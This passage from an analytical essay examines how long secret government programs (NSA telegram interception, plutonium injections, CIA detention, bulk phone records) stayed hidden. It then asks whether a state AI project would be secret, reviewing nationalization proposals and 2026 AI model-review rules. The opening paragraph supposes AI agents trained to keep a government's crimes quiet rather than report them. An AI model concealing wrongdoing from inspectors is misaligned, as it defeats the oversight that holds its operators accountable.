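The fall might be smaller in practice. Each supervisor would oversee a larger share of the project than a typical Manhattan Project worker did, so each would have more to reveal. With the FBI value of p, the chance of a leak among 200 people is still 13%. The AI agents could also leak information by mistake. In principle, developers could train them to report crimes to an inspector general, but a government that wanted silence could train them not to.

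The agents might still help a later inquiry, because they can keep detailed logs of their work, while human witnesses forget things and protect themselves. But the managers who want the secret kept may also control the logs, and may be able to delete them before an investigator asks for them.

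## How and when accountability returned

Many secret programs have left enough records and witnesses for a later inquiry. The fifth step of the argument, that accountability returns in a democracy, depends on this evidence.

Accountability can mean at least five things: the public learns of the practice (disclosure), an official body with access to the records works out what happened (inquiry), a new law or binding order forbids or limits the practice, the victims receive compensation, or the people responsible are punished. Governments often deliver some of these and withhold the rest for decades. The table gives dates for eight practices in the United States, France and Israel.

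| Practice and first year | Disclosure | Official inquiry | New law or order | Compensation | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US interception of telegrams, 1945 | 1975 | 1975–76 | 1978 | None | None |
| US plutonium injections, 1945 | 1976 | 1986, 1994–95 | 1947, 1997 | 1996–97 | None |
| CIA drug experiments, 1953 | 1975 | 1975–77 | 1976 | 1976, 1988 | None |
| Israel's nuclear weapons program, about 1958 | 1986 | None | None | Unclear | None |
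| Fallout from French Pacific tests, 1966 | 1998 | 2006, 2025 | 2010 | From 2010 | None |
| US nerve agent accident at Dugway, 1968 | 1968 | 1968–69 | 1969 | 1968 | None |
| US bulk collection of phone records, 2001 | 2013 | 2013–14 | 2015 | None | None |
| CIA secret detention, 2002 | 2005 | 2009–14 | 2009, 2015 | 2017, from contractors | One contractor, 2006 |

Hardly anyone was punished. One exception was a contractor who had beaten an Afghan prisoner, who then died. Nobody who designed or approved any of the eight practices went to prison for it.

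### Thirty years of telegrams

During the Second World War, US military censors could read every telegram that crossed the country's borders. In August 1945 Army officers asked the three main international telegraph companies to keep supplying copies in peacetime. According to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* (1976), the companies' executives agreed even though their lawyers advised them to refuse. The National Security Agency (NSA) took over the arrangement in 1952.

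The Army originally wanted foreign governments' messages. In the 1960s, the telegraph companies began storing telegrams on magnetic tape, which let the NSA use computers to pick out those of particular Americans. The agency kept a "watch list" that came to include civil rights and antiwar activists. In the program's later years, the agency reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

Congress had one early chance to decide whether this should be legal. In 1948 the Secretary of Defense asked for a change in the law, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in closed session, though not unanimously. The Pentagon then dropped the bill to avoid a debate on the Senate floor. Louis Tordella, the NSA's deputy director from 1958 to 1974, believed that no president after Truman had known about the telegrams.

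The inquiry that exposed the program began with a different scandal. In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the *New York Times* that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. Richard Nixon had resigned over Watergate four months earlier, and senators distrusted the executive branch. In January 1975 they set up a select committee under Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, to investigate the intelligence agencies.

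The Church Committee's staff nearly missed the NSA's copying of telegrams. In *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA*, Snider (1999), one of the two people assigned to investigate the agency, describes months without progress. Retired employees told him about unfair parking spaces and faked time sheets. In May 1975 the committee received some 800 pages of CIA employees' recollections of past abuses. Two passages mentioned the NSA, one of them about a New York office for copying telegrams. The NSA stalled until August, when a leak to the *New York Times* made its officials want to explain what it had done.

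President Ford telephoned senators to ask them not to publish, and his attorney general appealed to them in person. They voted to publish anyway, largely along party lines, and Church read the findings publicly on 6 November 1975. Snider knew of no other case in which a congressional committee had overruled a president to publish information he considered classified. The following spring, after the public hearings, the Pentagon said it had discovered two more sets of documents, which contained most of what historians now know about the program's origins.

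The Secretary of Defense had already ended the interception on 15 May 1975. Officials told the Church Committee that he did so because the telegrams were no longer very useful and the risk of exposure had grown. If the risk of exposure mattered, the inquiry helped end the program before the committee had published anything about it. The watch list had ended in 1973, after Justice Department lawyers found it by chance while checking for wiretaps in a criminal case.

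In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which generally requires a court order for intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. Activists who sued over the interception of their messages got nothing, because the government successfully claimed the state secrets privilege. Snider wrote in 1999 that the NSA had been scrupulous about Americans' communications since the inquiry, but in 2001 the agency began wiretapping without court orders again.

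### Experiments on people

In 1953 the CIA began testing LSD and other drugs, hoping to learn how to control people's behavior. Some subjects did not know they were taking part. That November, Frank Olson, an Army scientist, fell from a New York hotel window nine days after a CIA officer put LSD in his drink. The drug probably contributed to his death, but the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that many people, including his relatives, doubt that he jumped.

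The CIA stopped drugging strangers around 1963, after its inspector general objected. Ten years later its director had most of the records destroyed. The public first learned of the experiments in June 1975, from a commission that Ford had appointed after Hersh's story. In 1976 Ford banned drug experiments on people who had not consented, and Congress paid Olson's family $750,000.

More evidence kept appearing. In 1977 the CIA's director explained to the Senate Intelligence Committee that boxes of financial records had been newly discovered, having escaped destruction because a different office had filed them. The Intercept (2026) reported that documents released recently, more than 70 years after the events, confirm earlier CIA tests on Korean prisoners of war, who underwent lie-detector sessions without knowing they were research subjects.

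Accountability for the plutonium injections took even longer. Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its civilian successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to find out how much the body retains. The results helped set safety limits for workers in the weapons plants.

The Atomic Energy Commission found out about the injections as it took over the weapons program in 1947. It issued rules requiring patients' consent and some hope of medical benefit, but it also reversed a recommendation to declassify one of the reports. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *The AEC's Reaction* (1995), a declassification officer feared "a devastating lawsuit", and the reasons for secrecy evidently had little to do with national security. The commission would release reports only on experiments that satisfied its new rules, so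 the rules that protected future patients also gave officials a reason to hide what had happened to earlier ones.

The first disclosure changed almost nothing. *Radiation Redux* (Puchalla, 1994) traces the story to February 1976, when Arthur Kranish, the editor of a small science newsletter, reported the injections after noticing them in an official study. Few outlets followed up. In 1986 Representative Edward Markey published a 95-page report on 31 radiation experiments, including the injections. The *New York Times* ran a wire story on an inside page, and the *Washington Post* ignored the report. Some reporters thought Markey was too fond of publicity, and Reagan administration officials dismissed the report as old news.

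Eileen Welsome, a reporter in New Mexico, found a footnote about the injections in 1987. She spent six years identifying some of the patients, and her newspaper published their stories in November 1993. Most national papers gave them little coverage. Three weeks later Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, acknowledged the experiments at a press conference, and the story reached the front pages. The Cold War had ended, a new administration was reviewing old secrets, and O'Leary's chief of staff, a former antinuclear activist, had shown her the articles.

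Clinton appointed a committee of outsiders and ordered every agency to open its files to them. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* (1995) counted nearly 4,000 federally sponsored experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most used harmless amounts of radioactive tracer, but important records had disappeared. The committee also found that the government could still conduct secret research on people, in some circumstances without their informed consent. In 1997 Clinton ordered agencies to require informed consent for all secret experiments and to report each year how many they were running.

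The Roanoke Times (1996) reported that the government agreed in November 1996 to pay $4.8 million for the injections of 12 people. By March 1997 the total had reached about $6.5 million for 17 people, one of them injected with uranium rather than plutonium. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Secretary of Energy Fedrico Pena* (1997), an official said he or she believed two of the 17 were still alive.

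### Sheep again, and the Pacific islands

Accountability has occasionally come quickly. On 13 March 1968 an Air Force jet sprayed VX, a nerve agent, over Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test range in Utah. Some of it drifted beyond the range, and about 6,000 sheep in a nearby valley died or had to be killed. The Army at first denied any connection. Eight days after the test, Senator Frank Moss of Utah released a Pentagon document confirming it.

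The Army paid about $377,000 that year without admitting fault, and Congress restricted open-air tests of lethal chemicals in November 1969. Utah ranchers who blamed radioactive fallout for killing their sheep in 1953 had received nothing. The Dugway animals died suddenly, close to the range and within days of the test, so the cause was hard to deny. Even so, an Army study that called the evidence against VX "incontrovertible" did not become public until 1998. The Army had also been testing nerve agents in the open air since the 1950s, so this quick correction followed more than a decade of risk.

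France's first nuclear test in Polynesia took place on 2 July 1966. The tests were public knowledge, but officials did not tell people on the island of Mangareva that fallout had reached them that day. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and France moved its tests underground after 1974. In 1985, French agents in New Zealand sank a Greenpeace ship that was about to sail to the test site in protest, killing a photographer.

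Testing ended in 1996. Two years later a French magazine published military papers on the contamination, and in 2010 Parliament created a compensation scheme. Officials rejected nearly all the early claims because the law let them refuse whenever they judged the risk from radiation negligible. Parliament removed that clause in 2017, half a century after the first test.

### Disclosure without admission

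Israel's nuclear program was fully disclosed, but almost none of the other results followed. Israel began building a reactor near Dimona in the late 1950s, with French help, and said publicly that it was for peaceful purposes. In October 1986 the *Sunday Times* of London published photographs and a detailed account from Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician there, and experts concluded that Israel had a substantial nuclear arsenal. Israeli agents had already kidnapped Vanunu in Rome. A court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

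No Israeli government has officially confirmed that the weapons exist. The arsenal is a shallow secret in Pozen's sense, since any Israeli voter can read about it in foreign publications. Many Israelis seem to approve of this policy of ambiguity, so it may reflect what voters want rather than a failure of the outside checks. But nobody has put the policy to a vote, and parliament cannot properly debate the safety of weapons that ministers will not discuss.

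### Prisons that moved

The CIA's secret prisons came to light much sooner. The agency took its first important prisoner in March 2002, and in November 2005 the *Washington Post* revealed that the CIA was holding people in several countries, including some in Eastern Europe. The editors did not name the European countries, at officials' request. A week later a senior CIA officer had 92 videotapes of interrogations destroyed.

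In 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that the Geneva Conventions protected al-Qaeda prisoners, and President Bush moved 14 men from the secret prisons to Guantánamo Bay. He acknowledged the program but did not end it. President Obama ordered the prisons closed in January 2009, on his second full day in office. Congress did not write strict limits on interrogation into law until 2015.

Destroying the tapes backfired when newspapers revealed it in 2007. The Senate Intelligence Committee started asking what had been on them, which led to its 2014 report on torture. During that inquiry, CIA employees secretly searched computers used by the committee's staff, and the agency's director had to apologize. Federal prosecutors examined the deaths of two prisoners and charged nobody. John Kiriakou, a CIA officer who had publicly confirmed the use of waterboarding, did go to prison, after pleading guilty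 to revealing a colleague's name to a reporter.

### Surveillance after September 11

The warrantless wiretapping that worried Senator Rockefeller began on 4 October 2001, when President Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept communications with a suspected link to terrorism. The agency also began collecting bulk records of Americans' phone calls, which showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

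The first effective objection came from inside the government, while the program was still secret from the public. In March 2004 Jack Goldsmith, who ran the Justice Department office that advises presidents on the law, concluded that part of the program was illegal. The acting attorney general refused to approve the program, and several senior officials prepared to resign. Bush renewed it without the department's approval but gave way within days. That July the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court secretly allowed the disputed part, the bulk collection of internet records, under a different law.

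Two *New York Times* reporters had a story about the wiretapping ready before the presidential election that November. Officials told the newspaper's editors that publishing it would help terrorists and that government lawyers were satisfied the program was legal, so the editors held the story. The newspaper published it more than a year later, on 16 December 2005, when one of the reporters was about to reveal the program in a book.

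Bush confirmed and defended the wiretapping the next day but did not mention the phone records. *USA Today* described them in May 2006, but the government would not confirm the report, two of the companies it named denied taking part, and the newspaper later admitted it could not establish their role.

On 24 May 2006 the surveillance court secretly ordered companies to hand over the records. It relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The judges accepted that records of nearly all Americans' calls were relevant because the agency needed the whole collection to search for unknown contacts. A voter who read the statute was unlikely to guess this. Two senators on the intelligence committee warned in 2011 that the public would be stunned to learn how the government was interpreting the law, but they could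 not reveal the interpretation.

Meanwhile, Congress had responded to the wiretapping by legalizing much of it. A 2008 law added Section 702, under which the surveillance court approves the collection of foreigners' communications once a year instead of target by target. The law also protected phone companies from lawsuits over their earlier help. The challenge to the law, *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, failed for lack of standing in February 2013.

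Two weeks later, on 12 March, Senator Ron Wyden asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and added "not wittingly". Wyden had sent him the question the day before. Both men knew the answer was false, as did some of the other senators in the room, but secrecy rules kept the senators from correcting him in public.

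On 5 June 2013 *The Guardian* published a secret court order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. The source was Edward Snowden, the contractor who had copied large numbers of the NSA's files. Clapper apologized to the Senate for a "clearly erroneous" answer. In January 2014 a federal privacy board concluded that the collection had no adequate legal basis and found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation.

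The leaked order also let the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, prove that the government had its records. Earlier plaintiffs had lost because they could not prove this. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorize the program, but it did not order an immediate halt, because Congress was already debating the matter. On 2 June Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection of phone records, and the NSA stopped at the end of November, after 14 years of the practice.

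Nobody faced charges for running the program or misleading the Senate. Prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act within weeks of his disclosures, and he has lived in Russia since.

### What survived the reform

The 2015 law left the phone records with the companies and let the NSA request those connected to a particular suspect. Even this narrower system brought in hundreds of millions of records a year. After finding that companies had sent data it had no right to receive, the agency deleted its collection in 2018 and soon gave up the program. The program had cost about $100 million since 2015 and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

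Section 702, which was more useful to the agencies, outlasted the phone program. FBI searches of its data for Americans' communications fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Agents still do not need a warrant for these searches.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to agree on reforms. Collection continued because, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, court approvals already in force remain valid until they run out. According to lawmakers and their aides, the court gave its latest one-year approval in March, but the order was still secret when the section expired. Supporters hoped to revive the section before a new Congress met. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that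 a Republican senator planned to attach it to the annual defense bill. The senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, who supports the program, warned that the next Congress would pass "a very different 702".

### How long it took

The lags below run from the start of each practice. Correction means that the government stopped the practice or brought it under effective law.

| Practice | Disclosure lag | Correction lag | What brought it out | Still running? |
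|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegrams | 30 years | 30 years | Senate inquiry after Watergate | No, ended two months earlier |
| Plutonium injections | 31 years | 2 years | Official study noticed by an editor | No |
| CIA drug experiments | 22 years | About 10 years | Newspaper story, then a commission | No, for secret dosing of strangers |
| Israeli weapons | About 28 years | None yet | Leaker | Yes |
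| French fallout | 32 years | 8 years, for tests in the air | Military papers, after testing ended | No |
| Dugway accident | 8 days | 20 months | Accident outside the range | Yes |
| US phone records | 12 years | 14 years | Leaker | Yes |
| CIA detention | 3½ years | 7 years | Leaks to a newspaper; ended by a new president | Yes |

The median disclosure lag is about 25 years. For the seven practices that ended, the median correction lag is about eight years, but that figure makes public accountability look more effective than it was. The plutonium injections, the secret drugging and the French atmospheric tests all ended many years before the public learned the facts. Internal rules, an inspector general and foreign governments did more to stop them than domestic voters or judges. The later disclosures could still bring money and an apology, but they came too late to protect anybody.

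Disclosure had more effect when it came while the practice was still running. After disclosure, correction took 20 months in the Dugway case, two and a half years for the phone records and a little over three years for the CIA's prisons. In these cases, at least, the total delays differed mostly because some practices stayed secret longer than others.

The dates involve some judgment. For example, if the phone-records collection is counted as public from the *USA Today* story, its disclosure lag falls to less than five years. The slow cases are not outliers, though. Windscale's full report took 30 years to appear, and Nevada's fallout victims waited almost 40 years for a compensation law.

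### Was the presidency heavily checked?

After leaving the Justice Department, Goldsmith became one of the best-known defenders of the view that accountability works. In *Power and Constraint* (2012), he argues that the presidency after 2001 was subject to more scrutiny than in any earlier war. Reporters, human rights lawyers, inspectors general, judges and congressional committees all forced changes in detention, interrogation and surveillance. Goldsmith says Obama kept many of Bush's policies because by 2009 these institutions had made them lawful and broadly acceptable.

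Michael Glennon, a law professor at Tufts University, draws the opposite conclusion from the same continuity. In *National Security and Double Government* (2014), he argues that several hundred senior managers in the military, intelligence and law enforcement agencies make most security policy, and that the president, Congress and the courts give it legitimacy but seldom direct it. In his view, Obama kept Bush's policies because an election replaces the officials voters can see but leaves these managers in place.

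Each explanation covers part of the surveillance story. Until December 2005, the only effective resistance came from government lawyers, who reduced the program without telling the public it existed. Glennon would not count this as outside control. Then the newspaper story led to lawsuits and a new statute, much as Goldsmith describes, though the statute allowed most of what the NSA wanted. Goldsmith's book appeared while the bulk collection of phone records was still officially secret, and its strongest evidence concerns programs that had already leaked.

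Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, which a legislature with no real power could not have done. But the program had produced so little that the agencies could easily give it up. A vote to end something they valued highly would be better evidence against Glennon, and the struggle over Section 702 may lead to such a vote.

### The missing secrets

The table of lags includes only secrets that came out, which is the same weakness Hagen found in Grimes's data. This makes the average lag look shorter than it is.

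The error can be large. Suppose ten secret programs start in the same year and one becomes public every ten years, the last after a century. A historian writing 40 years after the start would know of four, with an average lag of 25 years, while the average for all ten is 55 years.

The same effect distorts comparisons over time. A program that started in 2001 can be in the table only if it was exposed within about 25 years, whereas one that started in 1945 could have taken 80. This may partly explain why the lags since 2001 look shorter. Some of the decline may also be real, because Snowden could copy more documents in a few months than an earlier leaker could have carried out of the building.

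The Church Committee's investigation suggests how easily a case can escape discovery. Its staff had legal powers, cooperative witnesses and a public that wanted answers, yet they found nothing on the NSA until two references turned up in CIA papers. If the CIA had left those out, the telegram program might have ended quietly that May, and historians might never have heard of it.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. Historians write more readily about long, scandalous cover-ups than about mistakes an inspector general caught in the first month, so a list of famous cases omits many quick corrections. Nobody can say exactly how the two biases balance. But quick corrections usually leave files that can eventually be counted, while nobody can examine the CIA's destroyed drug records or the lost radiation files.

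## Whether a government AI project would be secret

Delays of 20 or 30 years would be a warning about AI only if a government AI project were secret too. The third step of the argument is the prediction that it would be. Nobody can test this directly, because no democracy has taken over its leading AI companies. But several people have proposed doing so, and their plans differ a good deal in how much would be kept secret. In 2026 the US government also began reviewing private companies' most capable models under rules it refused to publish.

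### Who would run it, and who could look inside

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of such a project in "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028 and to move a few hundred leading researchers to a secure site. The companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud computing firms, so the state would not have to buy them.

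Aschenbrenner thought the AI companies' defenses against Chinese spies were far too weak, and he imagined the last stage of the work taking place in a SCIF, a guarded facility for classified information. He still trusted the government's checks and balances more than a startup's board, and he expected Congress to be involved because the project would need trillions of dollars. Seven members of Congress could arrange the funding for the atomic bomb, but a project on his scale would be too large to conceal in a classified defense budget of roughly $90 billion a year. Congress would know that the project existed, though most members might learn little else.

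The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI the top recommendation of its 2024 annual report. It proposed multiyear government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and asked that their orders get the Pentagon's highest priority rating with suppliers. The commission invoked the Manhattan Project for its funding and urgency, and did not specify how secret the work should be. The companies would keep running their own laboratories, but officials could classify their contract work.

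In February 2026, the government came close to compelling an AI company to cooperate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and threatened either to force the company to cooperate under the Defense Production Act or to declare it a risk to the military's supply chain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that the company was a danger to it. The Pentagon chose the supply-chain designation. An order under the Act would probably have left Anthropic's public business visible, but not its military work.

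Government shareholdings would affect secrecy less. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) cites reports that Trump administration officials had held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about federal stakes or profit sharing. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each large AI company. The government already took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, without a seat on its board. A small stake gives officials no new power to classify a company's work, and a company with listed shares has to publish audited accounts. The effect of half ownership is harder to judge because, if it gave the government control, the company would be subject to both the Freedom of Information Act and the government's power to classify.

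Security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders propose a much more open plan in their August 2026 essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. If the two companies failed financially, the government would turn their research divisions into something like the national laboratories, supervised by Congress. Local or regional bodies would run the data centers as public utilities. The models would be open and transparent, and the laboratories would try to make AI useful instead of pursuing AGI.

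But national laboratories can also do secret work, as Los Alamos and Livermore do when they design nuclear weapons. Switzerland is a better precedent for an open project. In 2025, its public universities and national supercomputing center released the weights and training code of a language model called Apertus, along with details of its training data. Apertus was well behind the leading commercial models, though, so Swiss officials had little reason to keep it secret.

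The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He first made the case in a column on 30 October, which described AI as a weapon of mass destruction in private hands. He suggests using the Defense Production Act, but that would be difficult because Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for what it takes. A seizure would also be impossible to hide from the courts. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. Ackerman dislikes how deeply the AI companies have embedded themselves in the security agencies, but a seizure under a defense law might well put those agencies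 in charge.

International projects could be open or secret. The founding treaty of CERN, the European physics laboratory often suggested as a model, rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) instead proposes a highly secure institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI. Officials from several member governments could oversee it, and some of them would have little reason to protect its managers. But a program with foreign partners can still be kept from the public, as when British scientists worked at Los Alamos without voters in either country knowing.

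The table compares the plans. Its last two columns are partly inference, because most of the people making these proposals say little about secrecy.

| Proposal | Who would control development | What would probably be secret | Who could inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's project | Security agencies, working through companies | Nearly all the technical work | Cleared officials and some members of Congress |
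| US-China Commission's program | Companies under government contract | Whatever officials classified under the contracts | Contracting agencies and congressional committees |
| Defense Production Act order | The company, under compulsion | Military versions and uses | The Pentagon and congressional committees |
| Government stake | The company's managers | Trade secrets and any classified contracts | Directors, auditors and regulators |
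| Schneier and Sanders's laboratories | Public agencies | Very little | Congress and the public |
| Ackerman's expropriation | The government | Depends on which agency takes over | Depends on which agency takes over |
| A laboratory like CERN | Member governments | Very little | Member governments and outside scientists |
| MAGIC | Member governments | Most of the technical work | Member governments |

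Thierer opposes both "hard" government control, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" control, such as a shareholding. He argues that trial and error in markets shows which ideas work. Under government control, he says, officials would have to decide in advance which companies deserved support and which technical approaches to develop, which would harm competition and innovation. He would deal with the risks through taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

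His objection would hold even if the project were completely open, since officials can back the wrong approach in public. Secrecy would prolong such a mistake, because outside engineers could not point it out. The objection seems weaker if the government held only small stakes in the companies, because they would still compete with each other.

### Why officials would want secrecy

Officials would probably worry most about theft. A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), made it national policy to protect American technology from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". The fear is reasonable. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways to attack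 the systems that hold the weights, and judged that AI companies could not yet withstand a determined operation by one of the most capable states.

Protecting a model's weights depends more on securing the computers that hold them than on keeping the program secret. The government could publish the model's safety results, its cost and the rules for its use without making the weights easier to steal. Training methods are harder to protect because an engineer can remember the main idea and share it outside the project. Aschenbrenner worried about these methods at least as much as about the weights, and protecting them is a better reason for requiring clearances and limiting what each employee can see.

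A government racing China might also want to hide how far ahead or behind it was. But Schneier and Sanders say Chinese and open-source developers are only a few months behind the leading American companies. If that is right, most technical secrets would be worthless long before the default ten-year classification period ended.

Publishing a detailed report on how a model broke into a bank's computers in a test could help criminals do the same, and a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass. These concerns justify hiding the details of certain tests, but not who runs them, what happens when a model fails, or which law allows the government to act.

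### Why an AI project would be hard to hide

A government would struggle to hide an AI project as completely as the Army hid the Manhattan Project. The largest AI data centers use as much electricity as a city, and Epoch AI, a research group, tracks their construction through satellite photographs and building permits. Thousands of people already work for the leading companies, and some of them are famous. If several hundred stopped publishing and going to conferences in the same month, their colleagues would notice. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed a similar silence and wrote to Stalin that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, which suggested they were working on it in secret.

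Security clearances would be another difficulty, since they normally go only to US citizens. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* that 38% of the top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, compared with 37% in the United States. Some have since become citizens, but the project would probably lose many of the people it most needed unless it left part of the work unclassified.

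The public also uses AI models. ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and outside researchers can test any model on sale. This would be an advantage over the bomb project, whose product nobody outside it could examine. But the model on sale may not be the best one. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected organizations, and a government could keep its most capable system to itself for much longer.

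All this would tell outsiders that a project existed, but not much about what was happening inside. The NSA's headquarters is visible from the road, yet the agency collected Americans' phone records for 12 years before the public had proof. A data center looks the same from the air whether its computers are answering homework questions or training a system that has just failed a safety test. A government AI project would therefore most likely be a shallow secret in Pozen's sense. Thompson's idea of debating the rules for secrecy in advance could work for such a project, provided officials published the rules.

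### Classified tests and a quiet testing center

The events of 2026 show how one administration handled such rules, though in a much milder setting than a state project. Private companies built the models, and the government only reviewed them. The public knew about the review throughout because it began with a published order. Officials would have far more to hide in a state laboratory. But some of the secrecy in 2026 protected companies' commercial information, which would matter less if the government owned everything.

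Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It told officials to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Those officials then share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The order also called for a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", organizations that the developer and the government would choose together for early access. The order specified that none of this authorized a mandatory license. Like most executive orders, it gave nobody a right to sue.

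A week later, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's most open source of test results, paused its public reports. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, had been testing models before release and publishing some of its findings. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report of 9 June, administration officials told CAISI to do this while they put the order into effect. The *Journal*'s unnamed sources linked the decision to fears that models like Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. They expected CAISI to keep testing models internally.

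The story reached Congress quickly. On 26 June Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked two White House officials in *CAISI Letter* to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". He accepted that the country had to guard against the theft of its technology. But he argued that publishing helped the United States compete, and pointed out that CAISI's reports had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and had warned American businesses away from them. Budd belonged to the President's party, but he could not compel an answer, because the power to demand documents belongs to committees, not individual senators.

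### Ninety minutes' notice

On 12 June the Commerce Department's export control bureau went much further than a voluntary review. Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against authoritarian government, sued the bureau and three other agencies. According to its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), the bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the directive as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Both accounts could be right if Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones.

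The legal basis was doubtful. Export rules restrict what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether they covered this case. A chatbot's future answers do not exist yet, and the bureau had previously said that potential access to information does not count as releasing it. The government could have controlled the models' weights directly under a Biden administration rule, but it had rescinded that rule in May 2025.

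The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The government could not have kept the suspension secret, because customers had lost a product they were using, but it did keep some of the terms secret. Protect Democracy says that when Anthropic first got permission to restore Mythos 5, it could offer the model only to a set of trusted partners that nobody has named.

Informal pressure left even less for outsiders to examine. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed leaks that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations. The administration had pressured OpenAI to restrict the release, but there was no public order that a customer or competitor could challenge.

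### The framework that only companies could read

Officials finished the voluntary framework at the end of July. On 4 August they presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, citing three people familiar with the discussions, reported that only participating companies would get the details, which would leave smaller developers, foreign allies and the public without them.

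The June order had made the tests classified but had no such provision for the framework. An unnamed White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials can keep an unclassified document from voters by not publishing it, at least until somebody leaks it or a court orders its release. This matters for the third step of the argument, which assumes that a government AI project's secrecy would come from classification.

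Leaks provided a rough outline of the framework within days. According to press reports collected in Protect Democracy's brief, it covers closed-source models whose advanced capabilities could endanger national security, but does not clearly define either part of that test. It excludes models that anyone can download. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access to it and restrict its own employees' use. These reports came from anonymous sources, so outsiders could not be sure of the framework's wording or what the sources had left out.

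People with quite different politics objected. In The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said there might be good reasons to classify the tests, but none to hide how the program worked. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the decision disappointing. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right had signed a September letter asking the White House to publish the framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the signatories told Trump that secrecy would probably reduce public trust in the government. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covered and whether companies could share models with foreign governments.

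The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". If so, the government may have a legal problem, because it would need authority from Congress to require permission before a release. Just Security predicted that courts would quickly block a mandatory scheme without that authority. But the companies best placed to sue have agreed to take part and want to stay on good terms with the government. Outsiders would find it hard to prove compulsion without the text or the correspondence.

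### Thirty records, all withheld

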